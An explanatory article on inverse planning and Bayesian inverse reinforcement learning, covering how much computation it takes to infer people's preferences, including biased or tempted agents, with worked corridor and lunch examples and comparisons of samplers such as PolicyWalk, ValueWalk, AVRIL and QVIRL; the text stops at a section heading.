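# The computing cost of planning inside inference, and its effect on modeling human biases

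## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse planning is a way of working out what people want from what they do. An observer, who may be a psychologist or a computer program, assumes a model of how people turn wants into actions, then works out which wants would have led a person to act as they did. Cognitive scientists use the method to explain how people understand one another. Machine learning researchers, who call it inverse reinforcement learning, use it to give computers goals that nobody has managed to write down. The method takes a lot of computing because, for every want the observer considers, a computer has to work out how someone with that want would plan. It takes even more when the model also allows for human failings such as temptation, false beliefs or short-sightedness, which may be one reason most models of people with such failings have been used only on small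 toy mazes.

### A walk to lunch

In a simple example, a person starts each lunch hour on the middle square of a five-square corridor, with a donut shop at the left end and a café at the right. Researchers describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations the person can be in, which are the five squares. Its *actions* are the moves the person can make, which are a step left or a step right. A set of rules determines which state follows from each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number, which some authors call utility, for how much the person wants it. Here, each step has a reward of −1, and for someone who prefers the café, a meal there has a reward of 4 and a donut 3.

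*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies the same description to golf, a much richer problem. The state includes the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, and each stroke adds a penalty of 1. The rules are uncertain because no one knows exactly where a difficult shot will land.

A *policy* is a rule that settles what to do in each state, and a *planner* is any procedure that turns a reward function and a model of the world into choices of action. Planners commonly work through the *Q-value* of an action, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action now and following the plan afterwards. In the corridor the easiest way to find the Q-values is to start at the ends and work back. Someone who prefers the café and stands next to it gains 4 − 1 = 3 by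 walking in, so a first step right from the middle has a Q-value of −1 + 3 = 2. On the other side, the square next to the donut shop offers 3 − 1 = 2 for walking in, against 1 for turning round and going to the café after all. A first step left therefore has a Q-value of −1 + 2 = 1. For someone who prefers donuts, the 4 and the 3 change places, and so do the 2 and the 1. (Many versions also shrink distant rewards by a fixed factor per step, the discount factor. Lunch is close enough to ignore it.)

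### From choices back to wants

A perfect planner who preferred the café would turn right every single day. People are less regular than that, and an observer who allowed for no mistakes would have to give up the café hypothesis on the strength of one donut. The usual remedy is a choice rule under which mistakes happen, but costly mistakes happen less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

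The probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the action's Q-value and β is a number. Researchers call this the Boltzmann or softmax rule, and they call an agent who follows it *noisily rational*. At β = 0, the person picks every action with equal probability. As β grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. With β = 1, the person in the corridor picks the liked option with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the other option with probability 0.27.

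Bayes' rule then runs the planner in reverse:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

R is a candidate reward function. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave R before seeing the person's actions. P(actions | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that reward function would have acted as this person did, which we get from the choice rule. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability the observer gives R after seeing the actions.

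An observer starts out undecided between two hypotheses, "prefers the café" and "prefers donuts", and notes which way a person sets off each day. Over three days the person goes for donuts twice and to the café once. The probability of these choices is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.144, if the person prefers donuts, and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, about 0.053, if the person prefers the café. The observer therefore gives the donut hypothesis a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or about 0.73. This is the same probability as after a single donut day, because the café day cancels one of the two donut days.

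The answer is a probability because several different reward functions can usually explain the same behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem for an agent who behaves optimally, and characterize all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is never very informative by itself, since it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to each candidate instead of looking for a single one. They illustrate the need with a four-state problem in which at least three quite different kinds of reward function explain the same behavior. They explicitly assume that the person is trying to maximize reward and that the person's policy stays the same from one observation to the next. In their version,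 β (which they write as α) represents the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way about one another. Sixteen participants watched dots move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals and rated, at set points along the way, how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings with several models that shared the choice rule above but differed in the goals they allowed. In the simplest model, the dot has one fixed goal, so a detour can only mean that β is low, which makes the dot's movement erratic. In another model, the goal can change along the way, so a detour can also mean that the dot has a new goal. This second model fitted the ratings best in that experiment. The result is good evidence about how observers think, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are true, because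 the dots followed scripted paths and had no real goals.

### Errors with a pattern

A limitation of the noisily rational rule is that, for any β above zero, it makes the better option the more probable one. Noise can explain why someone who prefers the café sometimes eats donuts for lunch, but not why they usually do. An observer who relies on the rule and repeatedly sees a person choose between the same two options will therefore infer that the person prefers the one they choose more often.

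In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer can easily predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but may also conclude that the person values smoking above quitting, which is false by the person's own account.

The smoker and the absent-minded café-lover make different kinds of error. Random error averages out with enough observations. A *systematic bias* is a departure from good planning that pushes the same way each time the same situation arises, so further observations of that situation only reinforce the wrong inference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who settles on asthma early and may then discount later signs of heart failure. Observing a hundred such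 diagnoses would be no more help in inferring the physician's goal than observing one.

Suppose the person in the corridor would rather eat at the café, and says so, but gives in to the smell of donuts on eight days out of ten. The two-hypothesis observer ends up assigning a probability of 0.998 to "prefers donuts". With a lower β, the observer would approach this wrong answer more slowly but would still move towards it.

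One fix is to include the bias among the observer's hypotheses. Suppose the observer gives a prior of one half to "prefers donuts" and divides the other half equally between a steady café-lover, who follows the noisily rational rule, and a tempted one, who ends up with a donut on seven days in ten (an invented figure). After the same ten days, the observer gives 0.69 to "prefers donuts", 0.31 to the tempted café-lover, and almost nothing to the steady one. The observer is no longer nearly certain of something false, but nobody could confidently distinguish the two remaining explanations using only the choices made in the corridor. Seeing the person take a longer route to avoid the donut shop would help, because that makes more sense for someone who fears temptation than for someone who prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues built agents with false beliefs and inconsistent time preferences so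 that a program could make such inferences.

There is still a case for the simple rule. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) say that the assumption of human rationality is false, and cite the work that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky led from the 1970s on how people's decisions depart from it. But they also point out that once an engineer knows a person's utilities, the assumption yields a prediction for any new situation. A catalog of biases may describe particular situations more accurately, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a setting that nobody has studied. Someone who adds temptation to the corridor has to decide how strong it is and where it operates, and may get both wrong.

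This probably partly explains why the rule has lasted. Horter and colleagues still describe it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. They object, as Evans and colleagues did ten years earlier, that using a fixed β means assuming that people's departures from their real preferences are uniform noise.

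### Why it mattered for machines

The smoker mattered to people who wanted machines to learn human values. Evans and colleagues argue that people will hand over decisions to AI systems only if the systems reliably act on their preferences, and that systems should learn these preferences because they are hard to specify formally in complex domains. Asking people is not always enough. In the slides for a talk on the same work, they note that people act on preferences they could not report in numbers, as any driver does. They also argue for learning a reward function instead of a policy, because the reward function is the lasting cause of behavior, while a policy is only its effect in one set of circumstances. The long-term hope was for systems that could help with high-stakes decisions in circumstances nobody had met before.

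However, an error in the reward function also carries over to those new circumstances. A system that mistook the smoker's habit for the smoker's values would try to make cigarettes easier to get, and a more capable system would do so more effectively. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research center with a strong interest in AI risk, announced an online book by Owain Evans and three collaborators that taught readers to build models of human planning that include biases and bounded rationality.

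Cognitive science and machine learning thus share one structure. Baker and colleagues use "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" interchangeably, and Evans and colleagues treat them as two names for one approach. The fields differ mostly in how they use it. Ho and Griffiths observe that cognitive scientists want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations and a great deal of background knowledge, so they tend to use Bayesian methods with neatly structured hypotheses. Engineers more often have large collections of expert behavior and want methods that scale to them.

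In both fields the likelihood depends on Q-values, which have to be computed from the reward function by planning. Knowing that a meal at the café is worth 4 doesn't give the probability of a step left or right. Finding the values 2 and 1 in the corridor required working back from both ends and comparing, at each square, what the person could do next. The figure of seven days in ten was invented, but a serious model would have to derive it by planning as a tempted person plans. Ramachandran and Amir note that to find the posterior probability of even one reward function, their program must first compute the optimal Q-values for it, which they call "an expensive operation". A different reward function generally requires a different plan.

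## What it costs to plan once for every hypothesis

To score one reward function against a person's behavior, a program goes through four steps. It proposes the reward function, plans with it, reads off the Q-values of the actions open to the person at each point, and puts those into the choice rule to get the likelihood. Then it proposes another reward function and starts again. Scoring takes little time next to planning, so roughly

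cost of inference = number of hypotheses × cost of one plan

Each plan takes more computation when the person's world is larger, and there are more hypotheses to plan for when the observer knows less about the person. The corridor example was small enough to work out with pencil and paper, with only five squares and two hypotheses.

### Counting the updates

*Value iteration* is the standard way to plan in a small world. The program keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state, all zero to begin with, and sweeps through it repeatedly. At each entry it makes this update:

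Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the largest Q-value in state s′, γ is the discount factor that the corridor example left out, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, weighted by its probability. With S states and A actions, a sweep makes S × A updates. Each update has one term if each action in a state always leads to one next state. If any state may follow any other, each update has S terms, and a sweep adds up S × S × A terms. Each sweep extends the plan one step further into the future.

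Suppose the person walks in a neighborhood of 14 by 14 squares instead of a corridor. They can step in four directions or stand still, and they plan 20 steps ahead. One plan takes 196 squares × 5 actions × 20 steps = 19,600 updates. Scoring a walk of 20 observed steps takes about 100 exponentials, five per step.

The neighborhood has three kinds of shop, and the observer considers ten levels of utility for each kind, which makes 1,000 reward functions. The observer also doesn't know how sure the person is that the shops are open, how steeply the person discounts the future, or how noisily the person chooses. Considering five levels for each of these makes 125,000 hypotheses. The person may also be a steady planner, one who gives in to temptation without foreseeing it, or one who foresees it, which brings the total to 375,000. Planning once for each hypothesis takes about 7.4 billion updates.

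A computer that made a billion updates a second would finish in about seven seconds. But every new unknown multiplies the number of updates, so with eight kinds of shop instead of three, the same computer would need eight and a half days.

Some of this repeated planning is avoidable. If the person plans as though they will make no mistakes later, the noise level β affects only the scoring, so the same plan works for all five levels. Most researchers treat β as known. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) do this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and remark that it is usual in the field. Treating β as known saves a factor of five here, but it assumes the person's noise level instead of inferring it.

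The computation due to the size of the world is harder to reduce. Suppose there are ten shops, and each may be open or closed. The person's best action on a given corner depends on which shops are open, so the table needs a separate set of Q-values for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. It grows from 196 states to about 200,000, and the whole inference grows to 7.5 trillion updates, which take about two hours.

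### When the person doesn't know

Those two hours are enough to model someone who always knows which shops are open. Modeling someone with false beliefs takes more computing, because people learn things on the way. If they didn't, the observer could plan in the world as the person imagines it. But a person who arrives at a closed café goes somewhere else, and a person with doubts may walk past the nearer shop first just to look. To predict that detour, the planner has to calculate the value of gaining information.

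A decision problem of this kind is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Because the person can't see the full state, the plan has to specify an action for each square and each belief the person might come to hold. A belief assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 combinations. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so no finite table can list them all.

Planning in our neighborhood is easier if the shops open independently of one another and one look shows for certain whether a shop is open. Each shop is then either unseen, seen open or seen closed, so the ten shops together allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states of knowledge. With 196 squares, that makes 11.6 million states, and one plan takes 1.2 billion updates. Planning for all 375,000 hypotheses would take the same computer five days. If a look can mislead, for example because a light was left on in a closed shop, there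 are more states than this.

### Inference inside inference

The choice rule also complicates planning when people know that it applies to them. To value a step toward the café, a person who expects to slip has to predict what they will do on the next square. That prediction assigns a probability to each action. The probabilities depend on the values of the actions, which depend on what the person will do on the square after that. The observer is making an inference about someone who is making an inference about a later self, and so on for 20 steps.

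A program that followed this description literally would try five actions at every step and work through 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. The table avoids this because many routes lead to the same square with the same number of steps left. The program can solve that situation once and look it up afterwards, which is why the count above was only 19,600. The table saves less work when the state includes what the person has seen along the way, because fewer routes then lead to the same state. When there are too many states to list, the program has to estimate values by sampling possible futures.

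Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out what that does to accuracy. Ordinary Monte Carlo estimation averages N random draws, and its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the nested case, each of the N outer draws depends on a quantity that is itself an average, which the program estimates from M inner draws. If the outer calculation is not linear in the inner one, the guarantee weakens to

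mean squared error = O(1/N + 1/M)

so both numbers have to grow. Taking the better of two options is a simple case of a calculation that is not linear. Suppose a person will pick one of two lotteries tomorrow, each paying 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both are worth 0, so having the choice is worth 0. A program that samples each lottery once and keeps the larger result gets −1 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Averaging a million such estimates only gives a more exact 0.5. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) makes the general point about programs that run one inference inside another: if the number of draws at any inner level stays fixed, some error remains however many draws the program adds elsewhere.

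With D levels of nesting and T draws in total, the best rate that Rainforth and colleagues obtain is O(1/T^(2/(D+2))), and it requires the calculation at each level to be smooth. Without nesting, cutting the mean squared error to a hundredth takes a hundred times as many draws. At that best rate, it takes a thousand times as many with one level of nesting, ten thousand with two, and another factor of ten for each further level. These rates describe the long run and leave out constants, so they don't predict how a particular planner will perform, but careless sampling is clearly unsuitable for a plan of 20 nested choices.

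Rainforth and colleagues also list ways to avoid the slower rate. If the outer calculation is linear, the two averages can be combined into one. If the outer draw can take only a few values, a program can make one inner estimate for each value and reuse it, which restores the ordinary rate. The table of Q-values works in a similar way, which is practical in a grid because a grid has few squares.

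Planning is again nested inside inference when an observer chooses which behavior to watch next. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who can ask a person to start from any square and wants the most informative one. The direct method draws reward functions from the current posterior, finds the policy for each, simulates walks from each policy, and scores every walk under every reward function. They note that the work grows quickly with the number of states. By concentrating the simulations on the most promising squares, they halved the computation needed for the same result on one of their two test grids, which measured 6 by 6 and 7 by 7.

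### Replanning along a random walk

So far the observer has listed every hypothesis on a finite grid and scored each one, a method known as *enumeration*. Enumeration stops working when the observer doesn't know in advance where the rewards are. If each of the 196 squares can have any of ten reward levels, there are 10¹⁹⁶ possible reward functions.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the list with a random walk. The program moves from one hypothesis to another so that, over time, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It then uses a sample of the visited hypotheses in place of the whole space. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, is based on this method.

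1. The program picks a random reward function, with one number for each state, and finds the best policy by *policy iteration*. This method alternates between working out what the current policy is worth and switching to a better action wherever there is one.
2. It proposes a neighboring reward function, which differs from the current one by a small step.
3. It works out what the old policy would be worth under the new rewards. With the policy fixed, this only means solving linear equations.
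4. If some other action now beats the policy's own choice in any state, the program replans, starting from the old policy. A few rounds are usually enough, because a small change in reward seldom changes the policy much.
5. It compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old reward functions. If the new one is more probable, it moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stays put.

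Because step 5 uses a ratio, the program doesn't have to add up probabilities over all reward functions. But it must compute the new Q-values before it can accept or reject a proposal, so a rejected proposal takes as much computing as an accepted one.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. This changes the likelihood, which depends on β times the Q-values, although they say it is not really a restriction because multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Smaller rewards make the modeled person more erratic unless β rises to compensate, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with β, so the guarantee is weakest for a competent person in a world with many states.

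Their experiments used random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One was a learner stopped before it had found the best policy. The other maximized its reward over a horizon slightly shorter than the full one. For both, PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. With 16 states, they could check PolicyWalk's posterior against the true distribution, and the two were close.

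Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, found the method much harder to use, writing that its inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". Because a few demonstrations give little information about places far from where the person went, they focus the inference on states similar to the ones the person visited. They report much faster convergence with solutions of the same quality. This helps when the person stays in a small part of a large world, but each hypothesis still requires a plan.

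### From Q-values back to rewards

The reward function determines the Q-values, but getting from one to the other takes many sweeps because each Q-value depends on others that the program hasn't settled yet. Going the other way is easy. Once value iteration has settled, the two sides of its update are equal:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Moving one term across gives

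R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If we know the Q-values, we know everything on the right-hand side of the equation. For the café-lover in the corridor, where γ is 1, a first step left has a Q-value of 1 and leads to a square whose best action is worth 2, so its reward is 1 − 2 = −1. A first step right has a Q-value of 2 and leads to a square worth 3, so its reward is also −1. Both match the reward for taking a step. On the 14 by 14 grid, the conversion takes one sweep of 980 updates, while planning takes 20 sweeps. The saving is larger when planning needs more sweeps, and much larger when planning means training a neural network.

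In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this conversion to build ValueWalk, a sampler whose random walk goes through tables of Q-values instead of reward functions. For each proposed table, the program scores the person's actions directly, converts the table to rewards, and looks up their prior probability. It also corrects for the fact that equal regions of Q-values don't correspond to equal regions of rewards, though Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this correction made no significant difference in practice.

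The second gain is that the whole calculation becomes smooth once a softmax replaces the choice of the best action, so the program can compute which direction raises the posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses that slope to propose reward functions that are far from the current one but still plausible. To separate the two gains, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk a Hamiltonian sampler. They measured the seconds each program took per *effective sample*, a unit that accounts for neighboring points on a random walk being nearly copies of each other.

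| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, Hamiltonian | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk. The Hamiltonian sampler accounts for a factor of about 13 and the conversion for a further factor of about 24. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. PolicyWalk's time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. At that rate, it would take more than three hours per effective sample on 1,000 states, so Ramachandran and Amir's largest runs probably produced few independent samples, unless their code was much faster.

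The two samplers produced matching posteriors on the smallest grid, so the speedup didn't reduce accuracy. ValueWalk also worked on three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Earlier MCMC methods could not handle these problems because their states vary continuously. ValueWalk replaced the table with a small neural network and ran the random walk over the network's weights. Training still took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor.

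The trick suits an observer who has no idea where the rewards are, because it pairs every full table of Q-values with one full table of rewards. When the reward depends only on the state, Bajgar and colleagues sample one value per state instead of one per action, so that the two lists have the same length. In the neighborhood with three kinds of shop, the reward function has three unknowns but the Q-table has 980 entries. Almost any table proposed at random would convert to rewards scattered over empty sidewalks, and it is less clear what to sample instead. The conversion also assumes that the person will follow the best plan from the next step on, so it fails for someone who will later give in to temptation.

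### Fitting the posterior instead of sampling it

When there are too many states for a table, planning usually means reinforcement learning with a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this training can take hours and that MCMC would have to repeat it thousands of times. Training a network took only minutes on their own, smaller tasks, but they still left the earlier Bayesian methods out of their comparison. This was reasonable, since five minutes of training repeated 5,000 times takes about 17 days.

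Their method, AVRIL, uses *variational inference*. Instead of sampling, the researcher chooses a simple family of probability distributions and adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. A neural network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the reward in each state. This alone doesn't remove the need for a planner, because measuring how well a distribution over rewards explains the person's actions still requires the Q-values for each reward it contains.

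Chan and van der Schaar therefore train a second network, which holds a single set of Q-values, together with the first. They train the pair to meet three requirements. The Q-values should make the person's actions probable, the distribution over rewards should stay near the prior, and the rewards that the Q-values imply should be probable under that distribution. Those implied rewards come from the same conversion as above, with one observed next step in place of the average. A number λ sets the weight of the third requirement. This method removes the inner loop, and they estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need. They concede that the shortcut is "theoretically suspect", since a Q-value belongs to one reward function and can't represent a distribution of them.

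It did let them work on data far beyond the reach of earlier Bayesian methods. They used daily records of intensive care patients to learn when clinicians put patients on a ventilator and when they also gave antibiotics. AVRIL predicted held-out decisions about as well as the best imitation methods or slightly better. The reward it inferred for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below the intensive care average. This is plausible, but it can't be checked because the clinicians' true reward function is unknown. On a small grid where the true reward was known, the inferred uncertainty was greatest in places the demonstrator had seldom visited.

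AVRIL's uncertainty was largest in the right places but too small overall. Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on a 3 by 3 grid with a goal worth 10 and a dangerous square worth −30. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower than ValueWalk's, and both true values were extremely improbable under AVRIL's. This is because AVRIL uses a single set of Q-values, and once those are fixed, the conversion fixes the rewards too, which leaves little room for uncertainty. AVRIL also failed to mark the dangerous square as worse than most others, because the demonstrator had never entered it and AVRIL doesn't use a model of the world. A version with a model corrected this. On the control problems, AVRIL took one to five minutes where ValueWalk took hours, but it needed more demonstrations to match the demonstrator.

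*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five short demonstrations. Each method produced an interval that should contain the true reward of a square 90 percent of the time. ValueWalk's interval contained it in 89 percent of squares and AVRIL's in 52 percent. AVRIL's result also depended heavily on λ. If λ was too low, its distribution fell back to the prior, and if λ was too high, the distribution shrank toward a single point. Policies planned from AVRIL's average reward did worse than moving at random.

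The same research group made the rival methods, so the comparison calls for some caution. However, the group tuned λ in AVRIL's favor on separate grids, and the 52 percent comes from checking against the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on the group's sampler being right. A 90 percent interval that is wrong about half the time is a serious fault in a method meant to show how sure the observer should be.

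Their own method, QVIRL, keeps the fitting but replaces the single set of Q-values with a joint normal distribution over all of them, including how they vary together. A neural network represents this distribution, and the conversion turns it into a distribution over rewards. V(s′) is the largest of several normal variables, which isn't itself normal, so they approximate it. On the random grids, QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in 90 percent of squares, and its policies did slightly worse than ValueWalk's.

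They then applied QVIRL to two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, using raw pixels as input, which they say no Bayesian method had managed before. From 20 demonstrations of each game, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no uncertainty estimates, scored 20.0 and 740. No sampler can yet produce a reference posterior for a problem of that size, so nobody knows whether QVIRL's intervals are as good there as on the grids. The demonstrations came from programs that followed the noisily rational rule, so the observer's model of the player was correct from the start.

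## Biased agents written by hand and inferred by enumeration

ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL all model the person as noisily rational. To infer what a tempted or misinformed person wants, a researcher has to write a planner that simulates giving in to temptation or acting on false beliefs, then run it for each hypothesis. Researchers who did this chose problems small enough for a computer to try every hypothesis on a list.

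### Three goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed participants a maze of 153 squares, in which a dot could move in eight directions or stay where it was. A table of values for one goal therefore had at most 153 × 9 = 1,377 entries. Until the dot reached its goal, each straight step or pause carried a penalty of 1 and each diagonal step a penalty of √2. The wall in the maze either had a gap or didn't, and one of the goals could be in any of four places, which makes eight mazes. Each maze had three goals, so 24 plans were enough, at any given noise level, for the model in which the dot has one fixed goal.

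The model in which the goal can change needs no extra plans. The program keeps a running probability for each of the three goals. At each step it moves some probability from each goal to the others, to allow for a change of goal. It then multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that a dot with that goal would take the observed step. In the version that best fitted people's ratings, the chance of a change was 0.25 per step. A further model lets the dot visit another square on the way to its goal. That could be any square, so the program may need 153 plans, one for each square, instead of three.

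Summing over all the hypotheses in a model gives the probability of the observed paths under that model, so an observer can also compare different kinds of agent. For the paths in the first experiment, the log probability was −641.9 under the model with changing goals and −651.6 under the one with a stop on the way. The paths were about 16,000 times more probable under the first model. In another experiment, participants predicted where the dot would go next, and the model with a stop did better. In each experiment, the model that best explained the paths also came closest to people's judgments.

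These models differ in the goals they assign to the agent but share one planner, which is given the whole maze. Baker and colleagues postponed modeling false beliefs, partly because optimal planning in a POMDP is intractable and they would have needed an approximation. In 2011 they published a model that infers an agent's beliefs and desires jointly.

### A planner that gives in

Evans and colleagues changed the planner to represent temptation, using *hyperbolic discounting*, a model from psychology. With an ordinary discount factor, a person who prefers $110 after 31 days to $100 after 30 will still prefer the $110 on the thirtieth day. Hyperbolic discounting divides the reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 and delays counted in days, $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so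 the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and is worth 55, so the person takes the $100.

The same reversal can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose a café is five steps up the main street, and a donut shop stands on the way, three steps up. Another branch of the donut shop is two steps in the opposite direction. A side street also leads to the café, in seven steps, without passing any donuts. A meal at the café has a utility of 11 and a donut 4, walking costs nothing, and k is 1. As the person walks up the main street, the two meals ahead are worth:

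| Steps taken | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 3 (at the donut shop) | 4.00 | 3.67 |

The café is worth more at every point except the one where the person could eat a donut immediately.

The person's next choice depends on whether they foresee this. Evans and colleagues distinguish a *Naive* agent, who expects to go on valuing the options as they do now, from a *Sophisticated* agent, who predicts their own later choices correctly. The Naive person takes the main street because the café by that route is worth 1.83 from the start, against 1.33 for the nearer donut shop, but ends up with a donut. The Sophisticated person knows that the main street will end in a donut, worth only 1.00 from the start, so they take the side street to the café, which is worth 1.38.

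In the formal version, a person's choices and values both depend on the delay d at which they imagine them:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the utility of the action itself, and EU is its expected utility including the future. E averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The next action follows the choice rule at delay d + 1 for the Naive agent and at delay 0 for the Sophisticated agent, because the person will use the delay-0 rule when the moment arrives. Both agents value the result at delay d + 1. When the person actually moves, d is 0.

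At the start, the Sophisticated person evaluates the donut shop at two different delays. They compare 4.00 with 3.67 to predict what they will do there, and use 1.00 to decide whether they want that to happen. The Naive person uses the distant values for both purposes.

This kind of discounting increases the computation needed for a plan. An ordinary planner with a lunch break of 20 steps needs a table for each number of steps left, or 20 tables. A planner that discounts this way needs one for each combination of steps left and delay, and 210 combinations fit into 20 steps. In the neighborhood of 14 by 14 squares, a plan therefore takes 205,800 updates instead of 19,600. If two of the three types of planner are tempted, the time for all the hypotheses rises from seven seconds to 54.

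### Why the shortcut through Q-values fails

The conversion that makes ValueWalk fast recovers a reward by subtracting the value of the next state from the Q-value of the current action. This gives the wrong rewards for the Naive person's walk. At delay 0, the best option is worth 1.83 at the start, 2.20 after one step, 2.75 after two, and 4.00 at the donut shop. Subtracting each value from the one before it gives rewards of −0.37, −0.55 and −1.25 for the three steps, but all three should be zero because walking carries no penalty.

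The error comes from using the wrong table. After the first step, the café is worth 2.20 to the person standing there, but only 1.83 to the person still at the start and imagining it. The correct subtraction, 1.83 − 1.83 = 0, uses the values at delay 1, but the person's actions reveal only the values at delay 0. A sampler could also propose a table for delay 1, but checking that table against a reward function would require the table for delay 2, and so on to the end of the lunch break, so the sampler would be planning again.

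An observer who doesn't know k also can't tell how much of the agent's apparent reluctance to walk comes from discounting. Evans and colleagues therefore ran the planner forward for every hypothesis.

### A person as a short program

They wrote their agents in WebPPL, a *probabilistic programming language* based on JavaScript. Programs in such a language can make random choices, and a built-in operator computes the probability of each result. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* explains the method using the example of a man choosing between two restaurants.

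A meal has a utility of −10 if it is bad, 6 if it is good and 8 if it is spectacular. At the Italian restaurant these have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and at the French one 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The program takes three steps:

1. It picks one of the restaurants at random.
2. It works out the expected utility of eating there, which is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one.
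3. It adds that number, multiplied by the noise parameter, to the logarithm of the probability of this run.

Collecting all possible runs gives the noisily rational choice rule. With a noise parameter of 1, Tom goes to the French restaurant with probability 0.89. The programmer describes how Tom chooses, and the programming language does the inference.

The tempted agents use the same idea in two functions that call each other. The first takes a state and a delay, and chooses an action by calling the second to get the expected utility of every action. The second adds the action's discounted utility to the expected utility of what follows, which it works out by calling the first to predict what the person would do in the next state. For a Naive agent, the second function passes the first a delay one step longer. The only change needed for a Sophisticated agent is to pass a delay of 0 instead.

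An observer of such an agent is a second program that contains the agent's program. The chapter *Social cognition*, in the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, explains that WebPPL allows one inference inside another, which suits reasoning about someone who is reasoning. The chapter introduces the idea with an observer who infers how strict a factory's widget tester is from the widgets it lets through.

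In the lunch problem, the observer tries to work out five things about the person:

- what they believe about the world, for example which restaurants are open;
- the utility of each restaurant;
- their type, which may be Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting;
- the discount strength k;
- the noise in their choices.

Evans and colleagues gave every restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. A donut can then be very attractive at the counter and regrettable soon afterwards, but there are twice as many utilities to infer. They put independent uniform priors on all five components, replaced the continuous quantities with a grid of values, and scored every combination. They kept the recursion manageable with dynamic programming, which reuses stored answers as the table of Q-values does. The inference is exact for the values on the grid.

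They also allowed for agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after every observation. Only a few facts were uncertain in these problems, such as whether a noodle shop was open, so the beliefs remained simple enough to enumerate.

### Three lunches, fifty judges

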